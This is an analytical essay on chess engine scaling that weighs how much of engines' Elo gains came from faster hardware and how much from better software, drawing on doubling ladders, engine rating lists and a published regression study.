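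The table sets the two ladders side by side. The node counts are Houdini's, and Stockfish's are up to 7% higher.

| Nodes per move, before and after doubling | Stockfish 8 gain | Houdini 3 gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | – | 303 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 335 | 280 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 201 | 237 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 277 | 208 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 86 | 179 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 175 | 156 |
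| 128,000 to 256,000 | 53 | 136 |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 67 | 134 |
| 512,000 to 1.0 million | 108 | 115 |
| 1.0 to 2.0 million | 35 | 93 |
| 2.0 to 4.1 million | 28 | 79 |
| 4.1 to 8.2 million | 20 | 78 |
| 8.2 to 16.4 million | 14 | 68 |

Stockfish 8's rating drops from 3302 at 17.5 million nodes to 3205 at 1.09 million, 2802 at 68,000 and 1903 at 4,300. Each step cuts compute by a factor of sixteen. The rating falls 97 points over the first step, which works out to about 80 points for a tenfold change in speed. It falls 899 points over the last step, or about 750 per tenfold change.

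| Nodes per move | Stockfish 8, Elo per tenfold | Houdini 3, Elo per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 to 66,000 | 747 | 751 |
| About 66,000 to 1 million | 335 | 449 |
| About 1 to 17 million | 81 | 264 |

The engines agree almost exactly at the bottom and differ by a factor of three at the top. Part of the difference may be luck, because hippke played only 100 games per match at the top, and steps of 14 to 35 points may lie within sampling error. Even so, if four games in five ended in draws, the margin of error on the 97-point total would be about 60 points, too small to bring it near Houdini's 318.

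The choice of openings may also have affected the results. hippke's sample command for running the matches doesn't specify a file of starting positions. If every game began from the normal starting position, Stockfish would probably have drawn far more of them at high speed, which would shrink the gaps.

The jumps at the lower end, from 86 points to 277 and back to 201, are too large to be sampling error in matches of 1,000 games. On hippke's machine, 4,300 nodes take about half a millisecond, so small timing errors may have changed the handicap. Laskos counted nodes instead of time, and his figures fall smoothly.

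A later Stockfish also supports Houdini's curve. It gained 218 points from eight times as much thinking time in 60-second games, or 73 per doubling. At about 1.3 million nodes per second, it searched roughly 2 to 16 million nodes per move, a range over which Houdini averaged 75 points per doubling. The close agreement is partly a coincidence, because the engines count nodes differently and the openings may not match, but it suggests that hippke's 14 to 35 points are the outlier.

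*Useful data* implies a larger gain for ten-second games. Stockfish with eight threads beat a single thread by 327 points, and lost by 66 points to a single thread with eight times as much time. Adding the two results gives 393 points for the eightfold increase in time, or 131 per doubling. *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* reprinted these figures in April 2023, so the version tested is at least three years old.

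### Why a doubling was worth less to Belle

Below a rating of 2800, Stockfish 8 gained about 225 points per doubling. Belle gained only about 77, although it was weaker and had more room to improve.

Most of the difference probably comes from how much more computation each extra ply takes. Belle needed about six times the speed to search one ply deeper. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Ed Schröder estimated that his much later engine ProDeo needs only about twice the time. If an extra ply adds 200 points to both, a doubling of speed adds 77 points to Belle and 200 to ProDeo. The agreement with Stockfish is only approximate, since neither the plies nor the ratings are strictly comparable.

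Better pruning therefore made faster hardware more valuable. This partly explains the interaction in the four-cell table, at least at speeds where draws do not yet hide it.

### Testing the rule of 50 to 70 points

Chess programmers often quote a fixed rating gain for each doubling of hardware. Grace found that forum folklore put the gain at 60 points for doubling processor speed and 40 for doubling the number of processors. hippke used 70 but conceded that the figure was "forum wisdom".

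On the Houdini ladder, a doubling is worth more than 70 points at every step except the last. To estimate what happens at higher speeds, Laskos fitted a curve to the results:

gain from the *n*th doubling = 323.4 / (0.0602 × *n*^1.592 + 1)

Here *n* counts doublings from 2,000 nodes per move. The formula gives 71 points for the thirteenth doubling, where Laskos measured 68, and 54 for the sixteenth, which he matched to CCRL's setting of 40 moves in 40 minutes on one core. For the other rating-list settings, he estimated about 70 points at 40 moves in 4 minutes and 45 at 40 moves in two hours. The rule of 50 to 70 points per doubling is therefore reasonable for the rating lists of about 2013, but far too low for a modern engine running on the slow machines of earlier decades.

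Kenneth Regan's *The New Chess World Champion*, written around the beginning of 2015, reports that the accepted gain from doubling speed had fallen from 50 points to about 30 in ten years. Regan cites no matches for either number, but the fall is plausible. He assumes that speed doubles every two years, which gives five doublings in ten years. On Laskos's curve, the gain per doubling falls from 50 points to about 35 after five doublings, so faster hardware alone could explain most of the fall. In an earlier thread, *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth*, Laskos had predicted a decline from 70 points to 50 by 2017.

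Regan then multiplied an average of 50 points per doubling by the nine doublings since Deep Blue's win in 1997 and got 450 points, about the gap between the human champion and the best engines of 2015. This calculation has the same weakness as Levy and Newborn's historical check. It accounts for the whole rise with hardware alone, but Regan himself credits better software with part of it.

Robert Hyatt estimated that a thousandfold speed-up adds 800 points, or 80 per doubling. The top ten doublings on the ladders are worth 863 points to Stockfish 8 and 1,246 to Houdini 3, so his estimate was not too high for that range. But on Laskos's curve, the next ten doublings would add only about 460 points for Houdini 3. A tester who subtracts the contribution of hardware from a total gain has to use the part of the curve that covers the speeds at which the machines ran.

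Self-play may also exaggerate the gain. A copy with more time evaluates positions the same way as its opponent but searches deeper, so it may exploit that opponent better than it would a different engine. In the ten-second matches between Stockfish 14 and 17 at unequal times, Stockfish 14 gained about 61 points per doubling with the openings that favour White and about 47 with ordinary ones. Both are less than half the 131 points from the self-play tests at the same time limit, though differences between versions and openings may account for some of the gap.

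Rating lists provide a check with varied opponents. In 2008, the SSDF moved to machines with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and ratings rose by 120 points on average. Grace estimates that each doubling of cores adds 30 to 60 points and the 64-bit system about 30, which would leave 0 to 30 for processor speed. That remainder is too uncertain to use, because the two doublings of cores could account for all 120 points, and a program unable to use the extra cores would have gained nothing from them.

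### Engines since 2018

In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (March 2026), Blass claimed that doubling an engine's speed now gives the best engines almost nothing, but he offered no test. The forum member syzygy replied that if this were true, a tester could halve the thinking time repeatedly without weakening the engine. Both can be right about different speeds. Stockfish 18 gained only about 10 points from running on four cores instead of two in one set of games from early 2026, about nine in ten of which were drawn. The same engine would lose far more than 10 points per halving in games played at a few thousand nodes per move.

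Those 10 points came from extra cores, though, not extra speed. In a test reported in *Elo gain by core doubling*, Stockfish 11 went from 64 to 128 threads but examined only 48% more nodes per second, and its average search depth fell slightly. According to the same thread, Stockfish 11 also had a contempt setting, which makes an engine avoid draws against opponents it expects to beat and can enlarge the measured gain. Komodo 14, tested alongside it, had contempt off by default.

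Engines with NNUE networks probably do benefit from extra cores in general, since a version of Stockfish released after Stockfish 12 gained a lot from running on eight threads. When Stockfish 12 introduced the network, some testers thought the engine had stopped benefiting from extra cores. *Engine Scaling* (2021) describes a CCRL result in which Stockfish 12 was no better on eight cores than on one. Some commenters blamed the network, and others blamed CCRL's procedure.

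Leela Chess Zero's gains appear to level off at a lower node count than Houdini's. Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480*, found that Leela gained only 1 to 7 points per doubling above 400,000 nodes per move, while Houdini was still gaining more than 100 at that count. Leela does much more calculation per node, so equal node counts do not represent equal compute. The result is hard to reconcile with hippke's report that Leela gains slightly more than traditional engines from extra compute, unless later networks scaled differently or hippke tested at lower speeds.

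### Why the gains shrink

Draws account for much of the flattening. As both sides speed up, the slower copy draws more games it would otherwise have lost, but it does not win more often. On the Houdini ladder, the share of draws rose from 16% at the lowest step to 67% at the highest. The faster copy's wins fell from 77% to 26%, while its losses were 7% at both ends. Fritz 6 shows the same pattern, with losses close to 11% throughout.

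The rising share of draws explains only part of the decline in the gain from faster hardware. At Houdini's lowest step, the faster copy won 11 games for every one it lost. By the ninth step the ratio was below 5, so extra compute gave it a smaller advantage even in decisive games. Over the last four steps the ratio stayed close to 4 while the gain fell from 93 points to 68, so draws explain nearly all of the decline over those steps.

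If the gains are shrinking because engines are approaching perfect play, the curve should reach a limit. Laskos added up his fitted gains over all further doublings and put a perfect engine at 4810 to 4877 on the CCRL scale. His simpler rule of thumb, 18,100 divided by the square of the natural logarithm of the node count, fits the measured range tolerably, but when another forum member, Ajedrecista, summed it the same way, the limit was 4541 to 4593. *Doubling of time control* gives a guess, based on Komodo's games against itself, that the gains vanish at only 3700 to 3800. Regan thought the limit might be below 3700 if the engines of the time could draw one game in five against any opponent. These estimates differ by more than a thousand points, so the ladders cannot show how close engines are to perfect play. Commenting on Laskos's results, Hyatt said more cautiously that the gain keeps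 diminishing but does not reach zero at any practical speed.

Searching deeper can also help less because it changes the engine's choice of move less often. Schröder (2002) reports in *The law of diminishing returns* that his engine Rebel found a new best move in under 2% of cases at each depth from 16 plies on. But when Hyatt and Newborn had Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies, the rate stayed at 15 to 17% from the ninth ply on. Heinz found a steady rate of about 15% with his own engine, DarkThought, in searches to 16 plies.

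The results may differ because Schröder counted whatever depths Rebel reached. In 2002 it probably reached 16 plies mainly in simple positions, where the best move was already clear. Hyatt and Newborn searched every position to the same depth, which is a better test, and their results give little support to the idea that decisions stop changing. But the changes may matter less if a deep search often replaces one good move with an equally good one.

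Guid and Bratko (2007) used Crafty, Rybka and Shredder to analyze more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. They found that the returns from deeper search depend on how good the position is for the player and on the quality of the engine's evaluation. Returns in chess may therefore not decline at a single rate, even at a fixed depth. An engine with a better evaluation could also gain less from search because it finds more of the right moves early.

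Programmers may also have caused some of the flattening by tuning their engines for particular speeds. In the discussion under *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke explained that major competitions reward strength in games of 3 to 90 minutes, while Stockfish's developers test most changes in much faster games. Nobody tries to make the engine play well at a few thousand nodes per move. A program tuned this way would lose strength quickly below its usual speed, so added speed would gain it more strength at the slow end.

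To test this, someone would have to retune a modern engine for very small searches and repeat the ladder. hippke guessed that Stockfish 8, run unchanged on old hardware, wastes perhaps "a factor of a few" in performance. At the bottom of the ladder, a doubling adds about 225 points, so recovering a factor of four would add about 450 points to the engine's rating on an old machine.

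## Rating lists and historical records

Volunteers have kept rating lists for chess engines since the 1980s. The CCRL (2026) Blitz list alone covered 1.96 million games by 2,782 programs as of 16 May, far more games than any test on matched hardware has included. The lists clearly show that engines have improved, but whether they also show how much of the improvement came from software depends on what the testers did when they bought faster computers.

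### What the testers do about hardware

The Swedish association SSDF began in the 1980s with dedicated chess computers, machines sold only to play chess. CCRL and CEGT started in 2005, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*.

SSDF testers play at tournament pace, which *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020) gives as 40 moves in two hours and then 20 moves an hour. Their newest machine then was an eight-core 3.6 GHz Ryzen with 16 GB of memory. An SSDF rating therefore applies to a program on a particular machine, and the top entry usually combines a recent program with a recent machine. In the four-cell table, the history of SSDF leaders runs along the diagonal, from the old engine on the old machine to the new engine on the new one, so it shows the total gain but not how much came from software and how much from hardware.

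CCRL's testers own different computers and adjust the clock to compensate. Under the original rules, which CCRL published on its forum, each tester timed a fixed calculation by one version of the engine Crafty and then set

minutes for 40 moves = benchmark time in seconds / 1.2

The reference machine, a 2.4 GHz Athlon 64 X2, finished the Crafty benchmark in 48 seconds and got 40 minutes for 40 moves. A slower machine that took 55 seconds got 46 minutes, and a faster one, an overclocked Core 2 Duo that took 28 seconds, got 23 minutes. The reference is now an Intel i7-4770K, which gets 15 minutes for 40 moves, and Stockfish 10 has replaced Crafty as the benchmark.

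The remaining rules remove most other influences on the results. Engines do not ponder or learn between games, they share a neutral opening book of at most 12 moves, and single-processor engines in the same match get the same amount of memory. Testers normally play 30 games between two engines and avoid pairings where the ratings differ by more than about 400 points. Engines from 2006 and 2026 therefore rarely play each other, and the rating gap between them comes from a chain of matches through engines of intermediate strength.

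CCRL holds hardware constant only approximately. Its benchmark runs on one processor, and the testers credit any gain from additional processors to the engine, so a fair comparison requires two entries with the same number of processors. Banks reports that CCRL now uses versions of engines compiled for AVX2, a set of processor instructions that handle many numbers at once. Engines with NNUE probably benefit more from these instructions than the benchmark engine, Stockfish 10, which has no neural network. Two machines that CCRL treats as equal may therefore not be equal for a modern engine.

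CEGT takes a simpler approach on one of its lists, where each side has 25 minutes plus 8 seconds per move. In Schüle's thread of June 2020, a member of the team said that all engines on it use a single core and that the testers don't adjust the time for different machines. They hoped to keep the same hardware for several years. That works well for comparing engines within those years, but it doesn't link the results to those from earlier or later machines.

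### Grace's reading of the lists

Grace used CCRL's fixed conditions to check that software progress was substantial. In 2013, Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, was rated 2892 on the list, and Rybka 4.1 was rated 3102 on equivalent hardware. (Grace gives the gap as 204 points, but the two ratings differ by 210.) Komodo CCT, the strongest engine on the same number of processors, was rated 256 points above Rybka 1.1. Faster machines explain none of this gain of about 37 points a year.

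On the SSDF list, by contrast, nearly all the progress at the top between 2007 and 2012 came in one jump at the end of 2008. The testers had moved from the Athlon to the four-core Q6600, which added about 120 points on average, and at the same time Deep Rybka 3 had overtaken Rybka 2.3.1 as the leading engine. The list alone is not enough to determine how much of the leader's jump came from each change.

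Grace separated the effect of the new Rybka from that of SSDF's new machines by comparing SSDF's list with those of CCRL and CEGT, which had not changed their hardware. The top ratings on CCRL and CEGT also jumped when the new Rybka arrived. The SSDF jump was larger by roughly 120 points, the amount that the new machines had added on average. The new program and the new machines therefore both contributed substantially to the SSDF jump.

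Ratings on a list can jump without any change in playing strength. At the start of 2012, all the top engines on CEGT's 40/4 list dropped by around 200 points. The programs of 2011 were still available, so Grace concluded that the testers had changed their method. Banks told her that the late jumps in CCRL's ratings probably came from experiments with the rating calculation. It is therefore much safer to compare ratings from the same edition of a list than ratings from different years.

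For the longer record, Grace had only totals that combine hardware and software gains. The top year-end rating on the SSDF list rose about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007, and a chart that L. Stephen Coles published in 1994 implies about 40 a year from 1960. For such records, she generally estimated the contribution of hardware and subtracted it from the total. She found the estimates for chess "very noisy" but consistent with hardware causing about half the progress.

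Estimates of software's share vary widely with the assumptions used. A rule of thumb on chess forums was that doubling processor speed adds 60 points. If speed doubles every two years, hardware adds 30 of the 50 points gained each year, which leaves software with 40%. If speed doubles every eighteen months, hardware adds 40 points and software's share falls to 20%. If speed doubles every two years but each doubling adds only 50 points, software's share is half. All these assumptions are reasonable, and in the tests of unchanged programs, the value of a doubling varied with the speed of the machine by far more than the 10-point difference assumed here.

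Across all six fields in her report, which range from logic problems to machine learning, Grace found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Software's share of the total gain was therefore between about a third, where it added half as much as hardware, and a half, where it added as much. Grace presented the report as a collection of first glances and warned that fields with good records of progress may be the ones where progress was unusually fast.

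### Twenty years of software on CCRL

Grace also saw almost no progress after Deep Rybka 3 arrived in 2008. Some programmers credited open-source engines with a burst of improvement, since anyone could study their code, but she could not find one in the ratings. Later editions of CCRL's lists show a different pattern.

The forum thread *Merger of the Also-Rans and CCRL 40/4* reproduces the blitz list of 31 March 2013, where Houdini 3 led with a rating of 3320 and Rybka 4.1 had 3202, both on four processors. In May 2026, Stockfish 17.1 led with 3792. Together with Grace's figures, these ratings form a series from 2006 to 2026.

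| Step | Conditions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rybka 1.1 to Rybka 4.1 | Standard list, equivalent hardware | 210 |
| Rybka 4.1 to Houdini 3 | Blitz list of 2013, four processors each | 118 |
| Houdini 3 to Stockfish 17.1 | Blitz lists of 2013 and 2026, four processors against eight | 472 |

The total is 800 points, but the last step includes a doubling of processors. Doubling added 30 to 60 points for the engines Grace studied, but only about 10 for Stockfish 18 when it went from two cores to four. Subtracting 10 to 60 points leaves 740 to 790. Using Komodo CCT's 256-point lead for the whole period up to 2013, instead of the two Rybka steps, lowers the total to 670 to 720. Software alone has therefore added roughly 33 to 40 points a year for twenty years.

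The last step is the weakest because CCRL recalculates all its ratings for each edition, and between 2013 and 2026 it changed the reference machine and moved from a time control of 40 moves in 4 minutes to one of 2 minutes plus 1 second per move. Comparing the ratings of engines that appear on both lists would show whether the zero of the scale also moved. Even so, the shift would have to be very large for the 472-point gain to reflect no real progress. Grace's flat stretch after 2008 was probably a pause of a few years, or partly a result of the adjustments to the lists.

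The most recent versions of Stockfish have continued to improve. Schröder, in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, reports that Stockfish 15 scored 37.1% against Stockfish 18 over 3,000 fast games, which converts to a gap of 92 Elo points. However, games between two versions of the same engine tend to exaggerate the difference in strength.

### Self-play inflation

Developers' own tests may greatly exaggerate the gains between versions. In hippke's comparison, Stockfish 3 and 13 were 631 points apart in the developers' tests but only 379 apart on CCRL, where both versions play many different engines. With a 631-point gap, Stockfish 3 would be expected to score about 2.6 points in 100 games against Stockfish 13, compared with about 10 points if the gap were 379.

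This is probably because two versions of one engine share most of their code. They evaluate most positions alike, so their games are decided by the few positions where the new code makes a difference, and the newer version is usually right in those. In games against an unrelated engine, many results depend on strengths and weaknesses that the update did not change, so the same improvement affects fewer results and adds fewer rating points.

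Self-play may not account for all of the 252-point difference between the two figures. The developers' choice of openings changed the gap between Stockfish 7 and 15 by about 100 points, and longer games on CCRL produce more draws. Nobody seems to have measured these causes separately for Stockfish 3 and 13. Christiano was very interested in how much self-play overstates progress, and hoped that direct tests of the compute ratio would avoid the question.

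A rating list can also disagree with the results of direct matches among the top engines. In Schüle's CEGT thread of September 2013, Larry Kaufman, a Komodo developer, noted "quite a disparity" between the two. He asked for a list based only on games among the top five engines, to check whether the disparity was real. So the choice of opponents can matter even when the engines are unrelated.

Rating gains measured in self-play are larger than those on a mixed rating list, so combining the two distorts the split between hardware and software. Dividing a self-play gain for software by a total from a mixed list would give software too much credit. The tests of faster hardware were also mostly self-play, and dividing their gains by the same total would give software too little credit.

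### The 70:30 estimate

hippke offered a quick split of this kind in the discussion under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*. The estimate was 70% for software and 30% for compute over 25 years, give or take ten percentage points. (hippke first wrote it the wrong way round and corrected it when Christiano asked.)

The calculation covered the eight years of Stockfish's development, during which the engine gained about 700 points at constant compute. According to hippke, compute grew about 400 times over the same years and added 375 points, at 70 points per doubling. Software's share is then 700/1,075, or 65%, which hippke rounded up to 70%.

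The figures for compute do not fit together. A factor of 400 is about 8.6 doublings, which at 70 points each come to 605 points. Software's share would then be 54%. But 375 points at 70 per doubling is 5.4 doublings, or a factor of 41, so the "400" may be a slip for 40. A factor of 41 in eight years means that speed doubled every eighteen months, a common version of Moore's law, whereas a factor of 400 would need a doubling every eleven months.

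The software figure is a bigger problem. It came from games between versions of Stockfish, as another commenter pointed out, and hippke described it as historically on the high side. The table shows the share recalculated with each published gap between Stockfish 3 and 13.

| Gain from software | Software share if hardware added 375 | Software share if hardware added 605 |
|---|---|---|
| 700, hippke's round figure | 65% | 54% |
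| 631, Stockfish developers' tests | 63% | 51% |
| 379, CCRL | 50% | 39% |

If 400 was a mistake and CCRL's figure is fairer, hardware and software contributed about equally. The same commenter also thought that 70 points per doubling was too high. At 50 points, 5.4 doublings add 268 points, and software's share on the CCRL figure rises to 59%. These numbers don't justify a claim about 25 years, because they all come from eight years in which one engine improved unusually fast.

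### A regression over sixty years of programs

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, came to a very different conclusion. They assembled a history of chess programs from Alex Bernstein's program of 1957, which ran on an IBM 704 mainframe, to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. Up to 2006 they used results against human players, and after that results from the World Computer Chess Championship. For 31 programs they compared the Elo rating with the number of positions the program examined per second, and fitted a straight line:

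Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second)

On this line, ten times the compute goes with 242 more rating points, or 73 per doubling. The designers of Deep Blue had planned on a similar figure, 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed. The line fits with an R² of 0.88, which Thompson and colleagues take to mean that variation in compute explains 88% of the variation in performance, and that other causes, such as algorithmic improvement independent of compute, explain only 12%.

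The same analysis for Go used 104 observations from 1990 onwards. Few Go programs had official ratings, so each program's strength was inferred from the rank of its human opponent and the number of handicap stones.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 31 | 104 |
| Measure of compute | Positions per second | Floating-point operations per second |
| Elo per tenfold compute | 242 | 246 |
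| Standard error of that figure | 16 | 24 |
| R² | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Typical distance of a program from the line, in Elo | 180 | 396 |

R² measures how closely the points lie to the line. Using the average rating as the guess for each of the 31 chess programs would give a typical error of about 510 points. Using the line to predict ratings from compute cuts that error to 180 points, so R² is 1 − (180/510)², or 0.88. Compute is therefore a good predictor of a program's rating, but this does not mean that it caused 88% of the improvement.

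The difference matters here because compute and software both improved over the same sixty years. By Thompson and colleagues' own estimate, the compute that chess programs used grew by 38% a year, or tenfold every seven years or so. A program with ten times the compute of another is then on average seven years newer, and it also has the benefit of seven more years of programming. If software adds a steady *s* points a year and a tenfold increase in compute really adds *h* points, the slope of the line will be

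measured slope = *h* + 7.1 × *s*

Many combinations of *h* and *s* give the slope of 242 that Thompson and colleagues found.

| True effect of tenfold compute | True gain from software per year | Measured slope | Software share of the yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 242 | 0 | 242 | 0% |
| 171 | 10 | 242 | 29% |
| 99 | 20 | 242 | 59% |
| 0 | 34 | 242 | 100% |

If compute had risen along a perfectly steady trend, all four rows would produce identical data with an identical R². Actual growth was close to steady. Thompson and colleagues' linear fit of compute against calendar year also had an R² of 0.88, so in this record the compute a program used is a close proxy for when it was written.

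Their Go results show the same thing. The compute used by Go programs nearly doubled every year, which at 246 points per tenfold increase would add about 71 points a year. Go programs improved by 84 points a year, although that average goes back to the 1970s. So if the slope measures the effect of compute, compute supplied about 85% of the progress in Go, not 49%. For chess, the same calculation gives 34 of 37.6 points a year, or 90%. The R² for Go is low because programs of the same speed differed widely in strength, but that variation doesn't show what raised the average.

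The R² also changes with the scale used for ratings. In a second set of regressions, Thompson and colleagues used the logarithm of the Elo rating, as economists do when they estimate how output depends on inputs. The R² fell to 0.80 for chess and rose to 0.63 for Go. The zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary, so the logarithm of a rating has no fixed meaning, and a true causal share could not depend on whether the logarithm was used.

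### What the regression counts as compute

Positions per second depends on the program as well as the machine. One shortcut in Stockfish's network calculation nearly doubles the engine's speed on the same processor. The regression counts such a gain as more compute, even though it comes from software. An elaborate evaluation has the opposite effect because each position takes longer to examine. Thompson and colleagues mention AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program, as an extreme example of putting evaluation ahead of search.

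In their conclusion they also widen the claim, crediting half or more of all improvement to computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". This counts adaptation, Christiano's third factor, entirely as hardware. That is defensible if the question is what would have happened without faster machines, since much of that software would then have been useless. But the remaining 12% does not measure how much programmers contributed.

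The ratings come from two scales. In the thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, Laskos mentioned a rule of thumb he had used, that one CCRL point is worth about 0.7 of a point on the human scale, with the two scales meeting at 2800. On that rule, the 3547 that Thompson and colleagues give for Stockfish 13 becomes about 3320 on the human scale, and its lead over Magnus Carlsen's best rating shrinks from 665 points to about 440. The rule is informal, but if it is even roughly right, ratings from computer-only events make the later programs look too strong compared with the earlier ones. The later programs also had the most compute, so the line of rating against compute becomes too steep.

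The same conversion narrows the gap between the regression and the CCRL lists. A software gain of 33 to 40 CCRL points a year since 2006 becomes 23 to 28 on the human scale. That is still most of the 37.6 points a year that Thompson and colleagues found for hardware and software together. The periods differ, and software may have contributed less in the decades before 2006, but it seems unlikely that its contribution was close to zero for half a century and then jumped to this level.

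### The case for a causal reading

Thompson and colleagues know that two rising trends can correlate without either causing the other, so they defend their causal language with evidence from outside the regression. Engineers in these fields run experiments that show more compute improves results. American weather forecasters, for example, let a calculation run for two hours instead of one to see whether a computer twice as fast would be worth buying. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on larger machines, which they would have been unlikely to do if the machines made no difference.

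Both arguments show that compute has *some* effect, which nobody disputes in chess, since every test of an unchanged program has found one. Neither shows how large the effect is compared with that of software. The argument from spending also applies equally to software, since companies and volunteers put years of work into writing better programs. Thompson and colleagues concede that the argument from experiments may be weaker for chess after 1997. The computers used for chess became cheaper, so their owners may have taken less care to prove that more compute would improve results.

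The most useful experiments measure the size of the effect, and those on older programs partly support Thompson and colleagues. Combining Belle's self-play results with Levy and Newborn's factor of six gives about 257 points per tenfold increase in speed, close to the slope of 242. Taken at face value, this leaves no progress to attribute to software. But Belle's figure comes from self-play at low ratings, where extra compute adds more points, and Grace rejected Levy and Newborn's historical estimate because it also implied, implausibly, that software contributed nothing.

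In a supplement, Thompson and colleagues add a statistical test that addresses the problem of shared trends. They compare changes rather than levels, asking whether an unusually large increase in compute goes with an unusually large increase in Elo. Steady software progress doesn't affect this comparison, since it adds about the same amount of Elo over any two periods of equal length.

For Go, the result holds up reasonably well. A tenfold increase in compute is associated with a gain of 209 points, with a standard error of 37. The relationship does not depend on the common trend alone, but it is still not proof, because a well-funded team such as AlphaGo's may have both a bigger machine and a better program.

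For chess, the estimate falls from 242 to 93 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 55 and an R² of 0.03. The 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to about 200, so the result is not significant at the usual 5% level. At 93 points, compute would account for about 13 of the 37.6 points gained per year, or roughly a third. At the top of the interval, it would account for three-quarters. Thompson and colleagues point out that the test may understate the effect because programmers need time to make full use of a new machine. Errors in the ratings also affect a comparison of changes more than a comparison of levels.

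The chess data in this test also looks wrong. It has 82 observations, but 31 programs can supply only 30 steps from one to the next. The typical error is 1,767 Elo points, but if each program lies about 180 points from the line, the error in a step between two programs should be around 255. The Go version has neither problem, with 103 steps from 104 observations and an error of 352. The chess version must use a different set of programs or a different calculation, and the figure of 93 deserves little weight until someone explains the discrepancy.

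A simpler check would be to include the calendar year in the original regression. Thompson and colleagues did something like this for oil exploration, removing the time trend before estimating the effect of compute on BP's drilling success, but they report no such result for chess. Because compute and year are closely related, the standard error would roughly triple, to about 46 points, which would still be small enough to distinguish a true effect of 242 from one of 99.

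More data of the same kind would help only a little, because the historical record contains hardly any entries for new programs on old machines or old programs on new ones. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment by hippke that tested a new program on old hardware. It found that a modern engine on a 100 MHz 486 processor from 1994 would have played at Kasparov's level, whereas Deep Blue needed to search 200 million positions per second to reach that level in 1997.

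## Matches between old and new programs at unequal speeds

Testers play matches at unequal speeds to supply pairings that the historical record lacks. Some have slowed new engines until older ones could compete, and others have run old engines on modern processors. The two kinds of match suggest very different amounts of software improvement, even when every result is correct.

### A phone against a desktop computer

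In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) describes hearing two strong players agree that engines had improved over ten years only because computers had become faster. To test the claim, he ran Komodo 8, then the top engine on CCRL's single-core list, on an LG smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a leading engine of 2006, on a quad-core i7 PC. Komodo took about 50 times as long on the phone as on the PC to search the starting position to 20 plies.

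Each side had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move, and the engines played each of three openings once with each colour. Silver had to enter Shredder's moves on the phone by hand and tell Komodo when to reply, so he stopped after six games. Komodo won four and drew two.

A score of 5–1 converts to a gap of 280 points, the figure Silver gives, but six games are far too few to measure a gap. If the engines had been equally strong, with wins, draws and losses equally likely, Komodo would have scored at least 5 points about 4% of the time. If Komodo had been 600 points stronger, it would have scored 5 or less about 5% of the time. The match is therefore compatible with almost any gap between 0 and 600 points.

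The ratings Silver quotes imply a gap smaller than 280 points. He gives Komodo 3232 on a single core, 462 points above Deep Shredder's 2770. A factor of 50 in speed is 5.6 doublings, so at 60 points per doubling Komodo would lose about 340 points by moving to the phone. With the remaining lead of about 120 points, it should score about 4 out of 6, so a score of 5 is not very surprising.

Even a tie would have answered the two players, because Komodo would have equalled Shredder with a fiftieth of the compute. But the factor of 50 comes from one engine in one position, and Shredder may have gained less than Komodo from the PC. Shredder was also no longer the best engine in 2006, when AI Impacts names Rybka 1.2 as the top program on the SSDF list, so part of Komodo's advantage was progress that other programmers had already made.

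The SSDF had published a longer test of the same kind by 2008, which Uri Blass quoted in the forum thread *Hardware vs Software*. Rybka 3 ran on the SSDF's old Athlon, while its opponents ran on the newer Q6600. Rybka beat Deep Shredder 11 by 20–19 and drew 20–20 with Zappa Mexico II. The sides were close to level, with a margin of error of about 65 rating points over the 79 games.

The Q6600 had twice the clock speed and four times the cores. Four cores are about three times as fast as one, so Rybka had a speed disadvantage of at least six to one. Blass pointed out that both opponents were clearly stronger than Fruit, the leading single-processor engine of 2005. He concluded that three years of software progress had been worth more than a tenfold increase in speed, and that hardware had not become ten times faster in that time. His estimate for software is a reasonable inference, but Fruit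 did not play in these matches.

### Kasparov's level on a home computer

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (August 2020), hippke asked how slow a machine could be and still let a modern engine play as well as Garry Kasparov. A hardware overhang exists when machines could already support much stronger performance than existing programs get from them. hippke ran about 10,000 games between Stockfish 8, slowed-down copies of it and a series of older engines, then matched the node counts to old processors using published benchmarks.

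By this estimate, Stockfish 8's rating drops to Kasparov's 2850 when it runs at 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz 486, a home-computer processor from 1994, runs about 70 million. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had 30 general-purpose processors at 120 MHz and 480 chips built only for chess. hippke put the overhang at slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute.

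In July 2021, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke replaced the instruction counts with the measured speeds of Stockfish 8 on old machines. This moved the estimated date for reaching Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. But the published figures do not give 1997 at any normal thinking time.

On hippke's ladder, Stockfish 8 reaches a rating of 2802 with 68,000 nodes per move and 2977 with 137,000, so 2850 takes about 83,000. The benchmark speeds are 1,000 nodes per second for a 33 MHz 386 (1989), 6,200 for a 75 MHz Pentium (1995) and 127,000 for a 500 MHz Pentium III (1999). If speeds grew steadily between those points, they can be used to estimate when a PC could first run Stockfish 8 at 2850, but the date depends on how long the engine thinks per move.

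| Thinking time per move | Speed needed, nodes per second | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 83,000 | 1998 |
| 22.5 seconds, the basis of the ladder | 3,700 | 1993 |
| 180 seconds, tournament pace | 460 | about 1986 |

Only the one-second row comes close to 1997. hippke seems to have matched nodes per *move* to nodes per *second* when assigning dates to the ladder. At 22.5 seconds, the revised benchmarks agree with the original date of 1994 within the method's error.

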